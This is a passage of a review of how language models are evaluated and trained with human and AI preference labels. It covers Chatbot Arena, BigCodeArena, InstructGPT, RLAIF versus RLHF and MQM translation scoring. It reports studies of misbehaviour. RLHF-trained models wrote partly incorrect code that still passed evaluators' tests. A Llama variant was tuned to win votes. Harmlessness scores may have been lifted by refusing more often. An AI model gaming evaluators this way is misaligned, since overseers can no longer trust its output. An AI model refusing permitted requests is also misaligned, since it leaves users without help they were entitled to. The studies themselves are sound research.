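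Developers can also tune models to voters' tastes. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, describes how Meta did this with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model built for the leaderboard. When asked for the time, this version replied with bold text, emojis and a list of options. Surge AI also says it disagreed with 52% of the 500 leaderboard votes it reviewed, a far higher rate than the academic checks found. The company has a commercial interest in persuading developers to pay for better labels. The Maverick example is more persuasive because it shows what can happen when a developer tunes a model to win votes.

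### Code that users can run

User votes came closest to expert votes on a site for programming. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends Chatbot Arena to run the code each model writes. A user who asks for a photo gallery or a game sees two working versions side by side, and can click through and edit them before voting. The site shows neither result until both programs have finished, so that users don't reward the faster model.

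Two programmers, each with more than five years of experience in the relevant languages, re-judged 470 sessions without seeing the models' names. They ran all of the code and had ten minutes per session. They agreed with the original votes on 80.4% and 86.0% of sessions, and with each other on 83.2%. The original voters therefore agreed with an expert as often, on average, as the two experts agreed with each other. The expert ceiling is a fair comparison here because all three figures measure agreement between one rater and another. The sessions covered ten models, whereas the Chatbot Arena check covered two match-ups.

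Running the code probably helps because it shows people errors they would otherwise have to find by reading. Code that looks tidy can still crash or draw a gallery in the wrong place, and someone who sees that happen doesn't need to understand the code to know something is wrong. Zhuo and colleagues report that most of the remaining disagreement concerned pairs of programs that both ran but handled inputs or error messages differently.

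AI judges offer some indirect support. Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 models to predict the users' votes, first from the conversation alone and then with the results of running the code, such as screenshots and error logs. Thirteen predicted the votes better with the results. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, although InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. But the users had seen the programs run before they voted, so a judge with the same information should predict their votes better even if the votes were wrong.

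None of these studies isolates how being able to run the code affects human votes. That would take two groups of users voting on the same programs, with only one group able to run them, and experts checking both. BigCodeArena differs from Chatbot Arena in its tasks, models and voters. Zhuo and colleagues recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, gave them detailed guidelines and required them to hold conversations of at least two exchanges. The re-vote used only sessions that had at least two turns and in which code had been run. Some of the "user" votes may therefore have come from people nearly as qualified as the experts who checked them.

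### Who counted as an expert

In the three main checks, only the BigCodeArena programmers re-voted on questions that matched their expertise. Chatbot Arena's requests ranged from poetry to medical queries, and the graduate students who re-voted on them were careful generalists with a search engine. They could catch a wrong date or an invented book but might have missed errors that only a practitioner would recognize. Their high agreement with users shows that users vote much as attentive, educated readers do, which is a weaker result than agreement with specialists.

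Three SciArena authors reviewed 150 votes from the scientific community. They set aside 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough. Of the other 133, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. They could see each vote and judged whether it was defensible, which is an easier test to pass than a blind re-vote.

In Search Arena, three expert annotators re-judged 100 comparisons and agreed with the users on 68%, leaving out ties. Miroyan and colleagues argue that some disagreement should be expected, because only the person who wrote a request knows the intent behind it. This is a good reason to trust users on whether an answer was the right length or addressed the right part of the question, but knowing the intent doesn't help them judge whether a cited page supports the claim attached to it.

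Work from 2026 doesn't yet settle how well users judge answers to expert-level requests. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to do well on a set of Arena comparisons called "Expert". The requests in this set are sophisticated and specific to a field, but the preferences come from Arena's users. A reward model that predicts these votes well has learned what users prefer on hard questions, which may differ from what specialists prefer. On medical requests, physicians have matched users' votes less closely, as the section on medical answers describes.

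## InstructGPT and its checks on new labelers and benchmarks

User votes mostly compare finished systems, whereas OpenAI trained InstructGPT on labels from non-specialists, then tested whether the gain extended beyond the people who had supplied the labels. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict the next piece of text and often failed to act on requests. When asked to turn a zucchini recipe into a shopping list, GPT-3 continued the recipe with a baking time. InstructGPT also began with the baking time, but then wrote the list.

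### Forty contractors and three training steps

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate requests. OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its own researchers on roughly 75% of the flags and rankings. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, most were under 35, about nine in ten had a university degree, and none had a doctorate.

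The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these to make the supervised baseline. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings. For the reinforcement learning, OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO and about 31,000 customer prompts, with no further human labels.

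A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The reward model learned by minimizing this loss:

loss(θ) = −1/(K(K−1)/2) × E over D of [log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))]

Here x is a prompt, w is the answer a labeler preferred, and l is the answer the labeler ranked lower. D is the set of all such comparisons, and "E over D" means the average over that set. The reward model's score is r, and θ represents the adjustable parameters that determine it. The function σ converts a lead in score into a probability by the Bradley-Terry formula. A pair contributes a loss of 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine ranked answers from counting six times as much as one with four.

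Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons (plus or minus 3 points). Part of that lead came from GPT-3 often missing the instruction. When the researchers added a few worked examples to the start of GPT-3's prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% (plus or minus 4). InstructGPT's win rate against the supervised baseline was 73%, which is the best guide to what the rankings added, since both models had learned from the contractors' example answers.

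The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. OpenAI also told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Labelers therefore preferred InstructGPT under a somewhat different standard from the one used to train it.

### Labelers who supplied no training data

OpenAI also hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors, without a screening test, and used none of their labels for training. Ouyang and colleagues report that these held-out labelers ranked the models much as the original labelers did and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. OpenAI had chosen the original labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers, so this result is useful evidence that the model had not learned only the researchers' tastes. The held-out labelers also agreed with one another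 slightly more often than the original ones did (77.3% against 72.6%).

To test whether reward models could predict the choices of new labelers, the researchers divided the original labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models predicted unseen labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labelers in their training set. They therefore kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing, which would be 50% accurate. They also predicted an unseen labeler's choice nearly as well as another labeler would have, since labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. But all five groups had passed the screening test, so this result doesn't extend to the unscreened labelers.

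These tests make it unlikely that InstructGPT had only fitted the quirks of individual labelers, but they can't reveal an error that both groups share. InstructGPT's hedging may be such an error. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. New labelers with the same instructions would probably reward hedging too.

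Labelers can also share a blind spot even when no instruction causes it. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiments, models trained with RLHF learned to write programs that were harder to read and partly incorrect but still passed every test the human evaluators had designed.

### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3 on this benchmark depended on whether an AI model or people scored the answers. An AI model trained for the task rated 25% of GPT-3's answers as both truthful and informative, and 69% of InstructGPT's. Human evaluators found an improvement that Ouyang and colleagues call "small but significant" in their results, although they write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave such answers about twice as often. In their acknowledgements,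 they thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarizing an article, labelers found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. A labeler can check for this without specialist knowledge, though the crowd workers who scored news summaries for consistency did it badly. OpenAI's labelers had detailed instructions and could ask researchers questions in a shared chat room, which probably helped, but no outside expert checked their labels.

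To test toxicity, the researchers had the models continue sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which often lead to offensive text, and scored the results with Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. Without any instruction, GPT-3 and InstructGPT had almost identical average scores (0.231 and 0.234, where higher is more toxic). An instruction to be respectful lowered InstructGPT's score to 0.196 but barely changed GPT-3's (0.233). Human ratings showed the same pattern. But when told to be biased and offensive, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 only 0.285. Training on the labels had mostly made the model better at following instructions, so it was less toxic only when asked to be.

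InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias. One test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ in a single detail, such as whether the mechanic who finished a repair is "he" or "she". A score of 1 means the model has no preference, and an 80–20 split scores 0.72. GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT scored 0.696 and GPT-3 0.796, and the test counts a lower score as more bias. However, the test measures how strongly a model prefers one sentence, regardless of whether that sentence is the stereotyped one.

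### Lost benchmark performance and its repair

The first versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, a loss often called the alignment tax. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in the prompt and with none. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and many DROP questions require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

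| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | Reinforcement learning alone | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, without | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag, without | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
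| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English, without | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

To repair the losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed text from GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning. The model then maximized a sum of two parts:

average of [reward − β × log(P(answer) / P₀(answer))] + γ × average of log P(original training text)

P is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and P₀ is the probability under the supervised model it started from. The β term is the usual penalty for drifting from that starting model. The γ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. The final InstructGPT models used this mixture, which had little effect on labelers' preferences. In a small model, raising the drift penalty instead, even to 100 times its normal size, didn't fully restore the benchmark scores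 and sharply reduced the reward.

The mixture reversed most of the losses, and on HellaSwag the final model beat GPT-3. The exception was DROP without examples, where the mixture recovered about two of the fourteen points lost. Most of that loss was already present in the supervised baseline, which was trained without preference labels, so reinforcement learning can't be the main cause. The split between the two training stages is approximate, because reinforcement learning began from a slightly different supervised model. But on SQuADv2 and translation, reinforcement learning caused most of the loss.

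Other researchers confirmed the tax in small models. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter model and found that its translation and reading comprehension declined as its reward rose. Their best remedy, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF, gave a better trade-off between reward and lost ability than nearly every other method they tried. On two of three benchmarks, it also beat replaying original training text, which is close to OpenAI's remedy.

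Larger models seem to lose less benchmark performance when trained on human preferences. Anthropic trained models of several sizes on crowd workers' preferences. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the small models declined on a range of benchmarks, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on average when the prompt contained no examples and held steady when it did. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was an exception. The same kind of training also raised programming models' scores on HumanEval, which tests a model's code by running it, even though the preference labels were about ordinary conversation.

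Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than the early results suggested. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, taught models new tasks and found that reinforcement learning preserved their earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did when both methods reached similar performance on the new task. Forgetting grew with the distance between the trained model's outputs and the original's. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the advantage mainly to training on the model's own outputs, as reinforcement learning does. The SQuADv2 and translation losses don't fit this pattern, but OpenAI's supervised and final models weren't equally good at following instructions, so the comparison isn't like for like.

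### Specialist questions

Ouyang and colleagues generally told labelers to skip items that required expertise they lacked, so specialist questions were probably rare in the labels. The 85% win rate describes requests that labelers felt able to judge. People don't always know when a question is beyond them, so some specialist items must have slipped through, but no specialist reviewed the answers. More than half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where a layperson can often tell which answer is better. The gains carried over to other ordinary raters and partly to benchmarks, which is more than the imitations of ChatGPT achieved. But the experiment didn't test whether a doctor or an engineer would have seen the same improvement in answers about their own field.

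Later work has used exams to test one part of this, specialist knowledge. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after. Some individual scores changed much more, rising from 52% to 63% on a chemistry olympiad paper and falling from 73% to 66% on an art history exam.

In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) found that the base GPT-4 model, before fine-tuning and RLHF, outperformed the released version by 3 to 5% across practice papers for the US medical licensing exam and other medical tests. On the licensing papers, the gap was about 2 to 6 points without worked examples and at most 2 points with five. Since the examples closed much of the gap, the released model probably still had most of the knowledge but was worse at producing it in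 the exam format.

Whether tuned models actually lose facts varies from model to model. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked Google's Gemma models for the areas of places, sampling several answers to each question. The base version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave the correct figure at least once for 95% of questions, and the tuned version did so for 69%. In Gemma 2 of the same size, the drop was smaller, from 82% to 77%. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) also found that base models generally knew more about specialist domains than their chat versions. But in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world statistical distributions, the tuned model matched or beat the base model overall in every family compared.

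These comparisons all cover the whole tuning process, so none isolates the effect of preference labels, let alone cheap ones. They do make it unlikely that RLHF reliably adds specialist knowledge. RLHF could still improve how a model uses the knowledge it has, for example by training it to ask about symptoms before giving advice, but a multiple-choice exam would not measure that.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) provides some evidence of such an improvement. Researchers trained three small models on general chat requests, using cheap feedback from AI-written rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). Although the training wasn't specifically medical, all three models then scored higher on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 healthcare conversations with criteria written by physicians. However, GPT-4.1 applied those criteria, so physicians didn't judge the answers themselves.

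A trained model can score lower on an unfamiliar subject even when training improved it about as much there. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a Llama model trained on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts reached a win rate of 90% on such posts but only 58% on news articles. Before training, its win rates were 45% on the posts and 16% on the news, so it gained 45 points on the posts and 42 on the news. News is hardly a specialist subject, though. In another part of the study, models trained on answers from a forum for engineers often answered cooking questions with an engineer's rigour, and general-purpose judges scored the results as helpful, though a cook might not have.

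Difficulty may be a bigger obstacle than subject. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training on easy questions helped less as the test questions became harder. That study used questions with known answers, not preference labels, but it suggests a drawback to letting labelers skip whatever they find too hard. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of more than 40,000 preference labels, NVIDIA used specialist annotators for science, programming and foreign-language tasks, requiring qualifications such as a relevant degree, work experience or fluency in the language. Its researchers considered having AI models role-play the specialists instead, but knew of no evidence on how well the models' preferences would match those of real specialists.

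## AI feedback against human feedback in summarization and dialogue

There is little evidence on whether AI models can replace specialist annotators, but much more on whether they can replace ordinary ones. In the most direct test, which began at Google in 2023, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*) trained some models on preference labels from people and others on labels from an AI model, then had people compare the results. The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in conversation and giving harmless ones. The human labels came from public datasets. OpenAI's contained about 92,000 comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic's contained more than 40,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness.

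All the models belonged to Google's PaLM 2 family, now several generations old. In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues used a large version as the labeler and trained a much smaller one.

### How the AI model labelled a pair

The prompt contained a description of the task, sometimes followed by worked examples, then the post, two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and the words "Preferred Summary=". Lee and colleagues took the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next word and rescaled them to add up to one. This preserves the strength of the preference, whereas a plain choice would record both a 95% and a 55% preference for the first summary as "1".

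The best prompt for summaries included definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and an instruction to explain the reasoning before choosing. The AI labeler matched the human label on 78.0% of pairs with this prompt and 76.1% with a one-line instruction. Worked examples helped only on harmlessness. On summaries, adding eight examples cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

Lee and colleagues calculated the AI labeler's 78% agreement with human raters only on pairs where the rater had been highly confident. People agree with one another on 73% to 77% of the OpenAI comparisons, but the high-confidence pairs are presumably easier, so comparing the two figures overstates how well the AI labeler does relative to another person.

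Language models also tend to favour an answer because of where it appears. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the large model stuck with the same position in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest model did so in 56% of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. To remove this bias, they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged:

P(A preferred) = ½ × [P("1") when A is shown first + P("2") when A is shown second]

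If the labeler gives summary A a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is the average, 0.6. If the labeler's preference depends only on position, and it gives A 0.9 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, the label is 0.5 and favours neither summary.

These averages are soft labels, and the reward model learned from them by minimizing

loss = −[p × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − p) × log σ(r(B) − r(A))]

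As in InstructGPT's loss, r is the reward model's score and σ is the Bradley-Terry function; p is the averaged probability. With p = 0.6, the loss is lowest when A leads by 0.41 points, which corresponds to a 60% chance that A wins. With a hard label (p = 1), training would keep widening the lead, however unsure the labeler had been.

### Skipping the reward model

A reward model goes out of date as training changes the way the model writes, so Lee and colleagues also tried a direct variant, in which the AI labeler rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Again they used the probabilities instead of a single written rating:

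s = Σ (from i = 1 to 10) i × P(i | prompt, answer)

If the labeler gives a 20% probability to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, then s, the probability-weighted average, is 7.1. This average can separate two answers that would both get a 7 if the labeler wrote a single rating. Lee and colleagues rescaled s to lie between −1 and 1 and used the result as the reward. A linear rescaling, (s − 5.5)/4.5, would turn 7.1 into 0.36.

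The direct variant must query the labeler about every answer the model generates in training, so Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the labeler. They also ran ordinary RLAIF with that small labeler, which shows how much the results depend on using a stronger one.

### What human raters preferred

Raters ranked the models' answers to each prompt, without ties. Three people assessed each of about 2,000 sets of answers. The table shows the share of comparisons that the first model named won, and an estimate of that share if both answers had been the same length.

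| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against supervised baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against supervised baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| RLAIF with small labeler against baseline | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct variant against baseline | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |
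| Direct variant against RLAIF with small labeler | 60% | 56% | – | – |

RLAIF and RLHF did not differ significantly in their win rates over the baseline or in head-to-head comparisons, but a study of this size could have missed a true difference of a few points.

Raters judged each reply separately for harmlessness. They marked 88% of RLAIF's replies as harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's and 64% of the baseline's. RLAIF's lead over RLHF is statistically significant, but a model that declined every request would get a perfect score on this measure, so some of the lead could come from refusing more often.

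The AI-trained models learned from PaLM 2's labels, but the people who preferred their answers had no part in producing those labels. This is a somewhat harder test than evaluation by new raters of the same kind as the labeler. It means the gain can't come only from a preference peculiar to PaLM 2. The gain could still come from a preference that PaLM 2 shares with ordinary readers, most obviously one for longer answers.

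### Length

Summaries from the RLAIF and RLHF models averaged 164 and 161 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. To estimate how length affected the raters' choices, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted those choices from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. RLAIF's win rate against the baseline fell from 71% to 59%, so more than half of its apparent gain over 50% was associated with length. In helpful dialogue, the correction made little difference.

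Some of that extra length added useful detail. In one post, the writer's mother had ordered them to return a used computer. The baseline's summary mentioned only the purchase, her anger and this demand. The RLHF summary added the prices and her rule against spending more than 2,000kr without permission, which is what the two were arguing about. A correction based on length alone treats useful detail and padding alike, so the 71% probably overstates the improvement and the 59% may understate it.

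Lee and colleagues also tested the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains preferences inferred from Reddit users' votes on comments. They report that after correcting for length, neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully improved on the supervised baseline. Since training on human labels failed too, replacing people with an AI model can't be the whole explanation. The paper mentions this result only briefly, but it is a reason not to treat the other two datasets as typical.

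### Reward model accuracy is a poor guide to the trained model

Reward models trained on human labels predicted new human preferences more accurately than those trained on AI labels, by 79.3% to 74.2% on summaries and 76.0% to 67.8% on helpful dialogue. Yet raters liked the models trained using either kind of reward model equally. The small labeler agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but a model trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time.

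This is probably because the small labeler often chose a summary based on its position. Averaging the two orders turns such choices into labels near 50%, which have little effect on the reward model. The remaining signal would then mostly reflect the labeler's weak but real ability to tell which summary was better, and a reward model can learn from that signal given tens of thousands of pairs.

The reward model trained on labels from the one-line prompt predicted human preferences more accurately than the one trained on labels from the detailed prompt (77.9% against 74.2%). But raters preferred summaries from the model trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or about 55% at equal length. This is a single pair of models, but it suggests that developers who choose a reward model by accuracy alone may choose the wrong one. The labeler's own agreement with people was consistent with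 the raters' preference, since it was slightly higher with the detailed prompt.

Collecting more opinions from the same AI model did not help. Lee and colleagues sampled up to 16 explanations per pair and averaged the resulting preferences. Agreement fell to between 72.8% and 76.2%, and 16 samples did no better than four. Agreement probably fell because getting varied explanations required randomness, which made some of them worse. The lack of improvement from four samples to 16 is consistent with the remaining mistakes being shared across samples.

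### Price, and mixing the two sources

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, based on GPT-4's 2023 prices for two queries of about 830 tokens (pieces of words) plus short explanations. They estimated that a human label cost $0.67, based on a post and two summaries totalling 304 words and the roughly $0.11 per 50 words that Google's labelling service charged. A human label therefore cost about eleven times as much as an AI label. Lambert's prices for 2026 imply a ratio of more than a hundred. Neither estimate includes the cost of training annotators or setting up and checking an AI labeller.

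Adding AI labels to human ones did not improve summaries in an experiment by Lee and colleagues, although the large price gap makes buying many AI labels and a few human ones the natural plan. They trained a reward model on the OpenAI comparisons, using both the existing human labels and new AI labels. The resulting summarizer beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on the human labels alone, and the two tied when compared directly. The AI labels mostly covered pairs that people had already judged, so they added little information.

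*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) got better results by dividing the work differently. It had an AI model label every pair, then trained a reward model on those labels. When the reward model's scores disagree with an AI label, the label is probably wrong or the pair is hard to judge. The method automatically reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement, sends a selection of the other doubtful pairs to people, and then repeats. On the same Reddit summaries and Anthropic conversations, it matched the accuracy of fully human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. Accuracy here means agreement with the original human labels, so any mistake those labellers shared counts as correct.

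Lambert describes a similar pattern in later research. Early studies that tested only chat found that AI labels could replace human labels entirely, while studies with broader tests, including reasoning, found that sending the difficult items to people worked best.

### Was the baseline too weak?

Outperforming the supervised baseline shows that preference training helped, but a better baseline might have made that training unnecessary. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open models were first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then trained on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second step might only have made up for the weaker teacher in the first.

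To check, they trained several open models on about 46,000 requests users had made to ChatGPT. Models trained to imitate GPT-3.5 typically gained more than 10 percentage points in win rate when they were then trained on GPT-4's preference labels. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better every time. Adding preference training to those models helped little or not at all, and the same held with Claude in place of GPT-4.

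Sharma and colleagues explain this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers typically rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference labels can only mark the better of two student answers, and few of those are very good. By imitating the teacher, the student learns better answers directly. The student would gain more from preferences if some of its own answers were already better than the teacher's.

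This criticism is relevant to the Google experiment, although Sharma and colleagues did not retest Google's models. The summarization baseline learned from mediocre examples written by Reddit users. Raters preferred the RLAIF and RLHF summaries to those examples 79% and 80% of the time, respectively. A smaller model fine-tuned on the large model's summaries might have done as well as RLAIF, but Lee and colleagues did not test one.

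RLAIF and RLHF started from the same baseline, so a weak baseline would inflate both win rates and would not explain the tie between them. On helpful dialogue, raters preferred the model trained with the direct variant 66% of the time. Imitation of a stronger teacher can't explain that result, because the labeler and the starting model were the same model.

Sharma and colleagues also relied entirely on AI judges. GPT-4 wrote the answers that the models were trained to imitate, supplied the preference labels and scored the results. Lambert notes that studies have found language models rate their own answers higher, which may have helped the models that imitated GPT-4. But the preference-trained models had an advantage too, because GPT-4 both labelled their training data and scored them. Only human raters could show which bias was larger. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback.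 They suspect that human feedback works better because people often recognize a good answer that they wouldn't take the trouble to write.

When no strong model is available to imitate, preference labels on weak models' answers can still be useful. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers from models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, treating the larger one's answer as the better. Imitating the weak answers made the 8-billion-parameter model worse, while learning from the difference between them made it better.

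### Ordinary raters and easy tasks

Lee and colleagues' raters were not specialists, and their tasks were relatively easy. A post and two summaries came to about 300 words, so a rater could check a summary against its source in a minute or two. That probably explains why they did better than the crowd raters in SummEval, who had to check summaries against whole news articles. It's also unclear who, except perhaps the author, would count as an expert on a Reddit post.

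The objection is stronger for dialogue. A helpful reply can contain a factual error that neither PaLM 2 nor an ordinary reader would notice, and the study included neither an accuracy benchmark nor a specialist review. Lee and colleagues say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

Even the summaries may have differed in ways that the overall ranking missed. Lee and colleagues found that RLHF summaries sometimes contained plausible but invented details, such as the writer's age, where RLAIF summaries did not, while RLAIF summaries sometimes contained run-on sentences. When raters scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not significant, but 70 examples are too few to detect an occasional invented fact.

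Later studies of conversation suggest that AI feedback reflects people's overall preferences better than their individual ones. In *RLHS* (2025), 30 people per scenario chatted with two shops' chatbots and chose the shop they preferred. An AI model made the same choice as the majority in all ten scenarios, though with so few scenarios the true rate could be as low as 69%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested whether an AI model could predict particular buyers' choices after seeing some of their earlier ones. It was right 61.6% of the time, which the study describes as too low to replace human evaluation.

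AI judges can also miss users' complaints. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared attempts to improve a chatbot's answers with and without the user's feedback. The attempts made without feedback fixed fewer of the problems users had raised, but an AI judge preferred them in most settings. Training on that judge's labels would reward the model for ignoring its users' corrections.

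*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses outdated reward models by adjusting the reward model as the trained model's writing changes. On Reddit summaries, this raised a small model's win rate from 57.0% to as much as 70.4%, which supports Lee and colleagues' view that outdated scores helped limit ordinary RLAIF. However, GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts, so the gain has not been shown to hold with a different kind of rater.

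### A human check in 2026

A study from May 2026 did check its judges against people. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained four models on about 13,000 requests for writing, instruction following and help with decisions, using no human preference labels. The reward combined up to three scores between 0 and 1:

reward = (rubric score + code score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

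An AI model gave the rubric score by checking the answer against criteria written in advance for that request, and the overall score by judging the answer as a whole. Small programs checked requirements such as a word limit. Weng and colleagues reduced α, the weight of the overall score, as training went on.

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, all four models improved on the writing and general chat benchmarks. To check this, Weng and colleagues took 150 prompts from those benchmarks and paired one 7-billion-parameter model's answers from before and after training. Three non-experts and four AI judges other than GPT-4.1 compared the pairs without knowing which answer was which.

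| Majority verdict | Trained model better | Tie | Original model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
| Four AI judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

People also preferred the trained model, choosing it in 85% of pairs excluding ties, compared with 83% for the AI judges. The main difference was that the AI judges often picked a winner where people considered the two outputs about equal, so a win rate from AI judges alone would have overstated how often a reader would notice the improvement.

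Weng and colleagues call this comparison a sanity check, which is fair. The three annotators were unpaid volunteers recruited internally. The comparison did not correct for length and covered only the weakest of the four models. The evidence for the other three comes from GPT-4.1's scores and from automatic tests of whether a model follows explicit instructions, and those tests resemble the programs used in the reward.

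Training didn't weaken the models' other abilities, although it had done so in early versions of InstructGPT. Weng and colleagues tested two of the four models on mathematics and science questions with known answers. One model's scores barely changed, and the other's rose on all three tests, including by seven points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

These tests cover some specialist knowledge but don't measure the quality of advice. The training requests included 3,000 invented decision problems from fields such as law, finance and healthcare, where an ordinary reader would have trouble spotting a bad recommendation. The human comparison used prompts only from the writing and chat benchmarks.

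## Machine translation, where professional translators checked both cheap raters and AI rewards

No specialist judged the summaries, chat replies or decision advice in those experiments with AI feedback. In translation, by contrast, professional translators have re-rated texts that crowd workers had already scored, and they have assessed a model that Google trained on rewards from AI raters. Much of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which collects translations of new texts from research groups and companies each year and has people score them.

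### How MQM turns errors into a score

Professionals who use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) don't give an overall mark. They read the translation beside the original, with the rest of the document in view, and highlight each error. Every error gets a type, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity. Major errors are real mistakes in meaning or grammar, and minor ones are small imperfections. The score is then a matter of counting. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, set the weights that later studies have used:

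score = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors

Lower scores are better. A sentence with one mistranslated word that changes its meaning, one awkward phrase and one misplaced comma scores 6.1, while text too garbled to analyse scores the maximum of 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with clear differences between systems.

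### Plain ratings from crowds and professionals

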